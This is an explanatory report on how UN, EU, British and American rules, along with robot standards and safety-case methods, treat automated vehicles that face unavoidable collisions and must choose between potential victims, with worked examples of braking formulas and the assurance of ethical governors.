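On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, such as EU members. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries like the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

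Regulation No. 185 was still a draft in early December 2026 and could enter into force around the end of January 2027. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying treaty six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force sooner, about a month after the vote. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not change any country's law by itself. Each party to a separate treaty should start bringing such a regulation into its own law or explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

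Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of No. 26, describes four main duties for makers:

- Run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for controlling hazards from the first design until the cars leave service, with regular internal and independent audits.
- Write a safety case arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
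- Test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible.
- Monitor the cars in service and report dangerous events to the authorities.

The draft sets no numerical limits on performance. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that both regulations rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

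Monitoring might eventually show how often cars have to choose between victims. In October 2026, EU representatives presented research on warning signs in driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A short distance shows that a car was in danger but doesn't show whether it had to choose between victims.

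### Unavoidable collisions in the UN draft

Three provisions of the January draft matter most in an emergency. The car's driving must not cause a collision. If a collision is unavoidable, the car must "aim to mitigate its severity". The car must also be at least as safe overall as a "competent and careful human driver", a phrase that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry body, quotes in its comments to NHTSA. None of the provisions that Sidley and the industry body quote specifies how a car should choose between people.

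In the running case, these provisions tend to favour braking. Swerving into the cyclist would cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened, while braking in the lane would fail to avoid one that the pedestrian had started. This distinction is close to Gerdes's duty of care. The duty to reduce severity doesn't help compare the options, because it concerns a single collision and doesn't specify whose injuries count. The comparison with a human driver doesn't help either, since a person with about a second to react hardly makes a decision.

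Official guidance could clarify the provisions but can't add a rule about victims. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a May draft that covers critical situations without creating new obligations. The forum received a later version in November.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that no car could meet an absolute ban on causing collisions, because something can block its sensors, other people behave unpredictably and every vehicle needs room to stop. It would prefer a ban on unreasonable risk. The objection is only partly right, since a car does not cause a collision just because someone steps out within its stopping distance. But a car with a blocked sensor might cause one, and so might the car in the running case if 80 km/h was too fast for the road.

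The draft is more specific about what happens after a collision, when the car must remain stationary unless a road safety agent directs it to move. Like a SLEEC rule, this is a default with one exception, and it would have kept the Cruise robotaxi where it had stopped. The industry body points out that help may be far away in parts of the United States. A car that stopped on someone's foot there could stay on it for much longer than the eight minutes that the Waymo in Scottsdale did.

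### Numbers in the EU regulation

The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which already forbids cars to rank people by personal characteristics, also suggests that makers could aim for no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours. The European Commission gives this figure in a footnote as an example based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and makers may use another measure if they can justify it. Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours is 100 times stricter.

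Even the EU's target is hard to demonstrate by driving. A fleet would need to drive for about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the target. At an average of 25 mph (40 km/h), that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance in Waymo's latest safety figures. The target also covers all deaths together, so a fleet could meet it while shifting risk from passengers to pedestrians.

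The tests are more concrete. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision is longer than

*T* = *v* ÷ (2*β*) + *ρ* + ½*τ*

Here *v* is the difference between the two speeds and *β* is the automated car's braking, normally 6 m/s². The car takes *ρ* = 0.1 seconds to start braking and another *τ* = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. If it is closing on the other vehicle at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), *T* is 16.7 ÷ 12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, which is a gap of 27 m at that speed. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

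The limit changes if the automated vehicle is carrying people who are standing or not wearing seat belts. The regulation then assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s² for a vehicle that cuts in, so *T* rises to 3.63 seconds, or about 60 m. A bus is therefore allowed to hit a vehicle that an ordinary automated car would have to avoid. But when a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, the assumed braking returns to 6 m/s², even with standing passengers. This is in effect a choice between victims, although the European Commission does not present it as one. Standing passengers must accept a greater risk of falling to protect a pedestrian or cyclist than to protect someone in a car.

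Town and country roads have separate tests for people who cross in front of the vehicle:

| Who is crossing | What the automated car must do |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian in plain view, at up to 5 km/h | Avoid the collision from speeds of up to 60 km/h |
| A cyclist in plain view, at up to 15 km/h | Avoid the collision from speeds of up to 60 km/h |
| A pedestrian or cyclist who was hidden | Reduce the speed at impact by at least 20 km/h |

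Suppose a parked van hid the pedestrian in the running case. The car slows from 80 to 46 km/h before the impact, so it easily meets the requirement. A car with the braking in the EU's formula would hit the pedestrian at 58 km/h and still meet it, although the risk of death at that speed is about a quarter in Monfort and Mueller's data. The requirement applies whatever manoeuvre the car is making, which counts against option C, because a car that used its grip to swerve and hit the pedestrian anyway would hardly have slowed down.

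Another EU clause covers vehicles that cut in too late and people who cross faster than in the tests. The car may then switch from avoiding the collision to mitigating it, for example by putting braking ahead of another manoeuvre, but only if the maker can demonstrate that this makes the occupants and other road users safer. A maker that wanted its cars always to brake would therefore have to show that braking was the safer policy. UN Regulation 157, which Hölzer cites in favour of braking by default, reverses the burden of proof by allowing a car to swerve only if that is at least as safe as braking. In the running case, whether braking is safer depends on which estimate of the pedestrian's chance of death the maker uses.

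An investigator might struggle to check any of this afterwards. The timestamp on the car's record of an emergency manoeuvre only has to be accurate to within one second, and the emergency in the running case lasts about a second and a half. The log must preserve the order of events, so the investigator could tell that the car detected a danger and then acted, but perhaps not how long the car had to compare the options.

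Few cars have had to meet these rules so far. The EU has allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. In March 2026 the European Commission began to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised car drives. The Act has no rule about choosing between victims. The government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

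The United States has no federal approval process for automated driving systems. Instead, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which must be objective and measurable. The federal government shares oversight with the states and handles safety standards, exemptions and defects (Balk, 2026, *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities*). Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its own regulations.

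NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead and will take comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and behaviour after a crash among the possible chapters. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard of which Koopman was the principal author, already describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that safety cases can work as binding rules. It argues that they regulate a company's paperwork instead of the car's performance, and that the result depends on the reviewer's judgement. Reviewers could disagree about whether a remaining risk is reasonable, but a car can pass every measurable test in the EU's table and still choose between a cyclist and a pedestrian in an indefensible way. A reviewer has to read the maker's reasons to discover this.

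### Standards for robots

Robots outside traffic come under different standards, and most of these do not address forced choices. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things, help people move, or carry people. It requires makers to ensure that a robot's wrong decisions do not create an unacceptable risk of harm. They can do this by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the damage a wrong one can do, for example by restricting the robot's speed and force. But a robot with restricted force may be too weak to hold a patient who slips.

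BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016, applies the method of safety assessment to ethics. An ethical hazard is anything that could cause ethical harm, which includes damage to people's psychological wellbeing and to society. The designer lists the hazards, judges how serious each one is and chooses a way to reduce it. The 2016 edition describes 20 hazards, such as deceiving users or making them depend on the robot. Nobody can certify a robot to BS 8611, because it contains advice rather than requirements. It concerns the designer's decisions rather than the robot's, which fits Winfield's current view.

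IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that Winfield helped write, defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, a robot at level 3 can explain what it has just done, and one at level 4 can also answer questions about what it would do in other situations. A consequence engine suits this standard well because it already compares the predicted results of several actions. A network that turns camera images directly into movements would need some other way to produce a truthful explanation.

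Event recorders help investigators understand accidents. In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an ethical black box modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, and Bremner and colleagues later used such a recorder. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, partly meets the proposal by requiring certain self-learning machines to record their safety-related decisions and makers to keep the data for a year. For vehicles, a UN group that first met on 30 November 2026 is considering better recorders, including ones whose data can survive a fire after a crash.

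### How ethics enters a safety case

Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, extend the safety case to cover ethical decisions. They distinguish engineering ethics, the developers' professional conduct, from implemented ethics, how the finished car balances one risk against another. An honest and careful team can still build a car that treats cyclists badly, so evidence about the team is not enough.

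British law requires makers to keep a system's overall risk as low as reasonably practicable. Menon and Alexander point out that several designs can meet this test and still distribute the risk differently. In the Munich simulations, the selfish planner caused almost the same total harm as the planner with survey weights, but more than twice as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists. A safety case that reported only total harm would show little difference between the two planners.

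To make the distribution visible, the maker states an ethical position, turns it into safety requirements and provides evidence that the car meets them. Menon and Alexander leave the choice of position to the maker, within the limits of human rights law. Suppose a maker adopts Gerdes's principle that a car must not endanger a bystander to escape a collision. The argument might then run as follows:

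1. No swerve may expose a bystander to more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death.
2. A cyclist in the running case has a 0.6 chance of dying if hit, so the chance of hitting him must stay below 1 in 6,000.
3. If errors in the predicted gap follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 cm, the car must plan to miss him by at least 1.8 m.
4. Track tests and recorded traffic show that the errors really are that small, and that the car refuses any swerve with a smaller gap.

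An inspector can test the last two steps. The argument can't prove that the first step's figure of 1 in 10,000 is right, but it lets a critic who disagrees with the principle see that this figure was the important choice and ask who approved it.

In 2023 Zoe Porter and colleagues at the University of York proposed a broader argument, whose main claim is that using a particular system in a particular place is ethically acceptable. The maker first has to show that the system brings benefits, and that the remaining risk of harm and any limits on people's control over their own lives are tolerable. It then has to show that these benefits, risks and limits are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Transparency supports the whole argument because outsiders need to see the evidence to challenge it.

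Porter and colleagues work through the example of an imaginary robotaxi service in a city centre. They include people whom an ordinary safety case can leave out, such as a pedestrian who never uses robotaxis but shares the street with them. They ask whether that pedestrian's extra risk is fair even if total deaths fall. Like Menon and Alexander's method, their approach organises the disagreement without resolving it, because people with different views of fairness will disagree about whether the evidence supports the claim.

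### A safety case for a car with a governor

No maker has published a safety case for a car with an ethical governor. Such a case would need at least the claims below. The gaps come from problems researchers have already found in simulations, proofs and crash investigations.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are lawful and someone answers for them | Legal review, published rules, a named person who approved them | The law leaves open whether to add up the risks to different people |
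| The governor follows its rules | Model checking | The proof lapses when someone edits the rules |
| Its information is good enough | Tests of detection and prediction, records of near misses | An error of 3.5 cm can reverse the choice |
| The car can carry out the chosen manoeuvre | Track tests at the limit of the tyres' grip | Tyres and road surfaces vary |
| The governor rarely acts when it should not | Trials in which it records its decisions but cannot act | Very rare errors take millions of miles to find |
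| Nobody can secretly change the rules | Security audits, checks on the installed software | A dishonest maker controls the checks |
| People are safer with the governor than without it | Simulations that compare it with a car that always brakes | Real emergencies are too rare to confirm the result |

Wrong interventions deserve particular attention, because a governor that acts in rare emergencies has far more chances to act needlessly than to act when needed. Menon and Alexander describe a similar problem in obstacle detection. More sensitive software detects more real obstacles, but it also makes the car brake for ones that aren't there, which can cause a crash.

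An example with invented figures shows how rare such mistakes would have to be. Suppose a real choice between victims arises once in 100 million miles, and the governor lowers the total risk of death by 0.05 each time, the difference between options A and C. It then saves an average of 0.05 lives per 100 million miles. If each needless emergency manoeuvre has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, 500 of them would cancel that benefit, so they would have to happen less than once every 200,000 miles for the governor to save lives overall. If the manoeuvre is a swerve with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, the limit is one every 2 million miles.

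A large fleet could check the stricter limit without putting anyone at risk by having the governor only record what it would have done. Six million miles without a needless intervention would be enough for 95% confidence. The benefit is much harder to confirm because, on these figures, a fleet that drove Waymo's 270 million miles would face about three real choices. The maker would have to rely on simulations to show the benefit that justifies having a governor.

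A governor may also offer no advantage over always braking. With the more realistic injury figure for the pedestrian, a governor that minimised total risk would also brake in the running case, so it would add software, possible faults and a target for hackers without changing the outcome. A governor is useful only in emergencies where braking is clearly worse and the car can tell that it is, such as when the next lane is empty. But an ordinary collision-avoidance function can handle an empty lane without ranking people.

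### Safety monitors already in use

Engineers already let simple components override complex ones. Automatic emergency braking, required on new cars in the EU since 2024, brakes when the driver does not. Some factory robots slow down or stop when a sensor detects a person within a set distance. Waymo has described a separate collision-avoidance system that backs up its main driving software.

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers decided that it should first do no harm, second avoid getting in the pilot's way, and third prevent collisions. They put avoiding wrong interventions first because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with normal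 flying, as Uber's developers switched off emergency braking in Tempe.

Like a governor, each of these monitors checks a few measurable conditions and can replace a command. They are easier to assure because their designers chose a single response in advance, such as stopping or climbing, and could show that it was nearly always safer than carrying on. The pull-up manoeuvre involves no trade-off between the pilot and someone on the ground. An ethical governor for unavoidable harm has to work where no such response exists, so its safety case needs a defence of its ranking of outcomes as well as evidence that the governor works.

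If a car had both kinds of component, its designers would also have to decide which one took priority. Emergency braking that always overrode the governor would prevent most swerves, including good ones. A governor that could cancel emergency braking could cause a fatal swerve if the car wrongly identified a lane as empty. One compromise would let the governor choose a steering path only while the brakes stayed on, but in the running example the car would then probably not move far enough sideways to miss the pedestrian.

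No approved vehicle or commercial robot is publicly known to carry an ethical governor like those Arkin or Winfield built. The nearest equivalent in robotics is Google DeepMind's learned checks on whether an instruction is safe. Carmakers publish little about how their planners weigh one person's risk against another's, so a similar component could exist without outsiders knowing. The EU requires makers to describe the driving system's logic to the approval authority, which would let officials find such a component.
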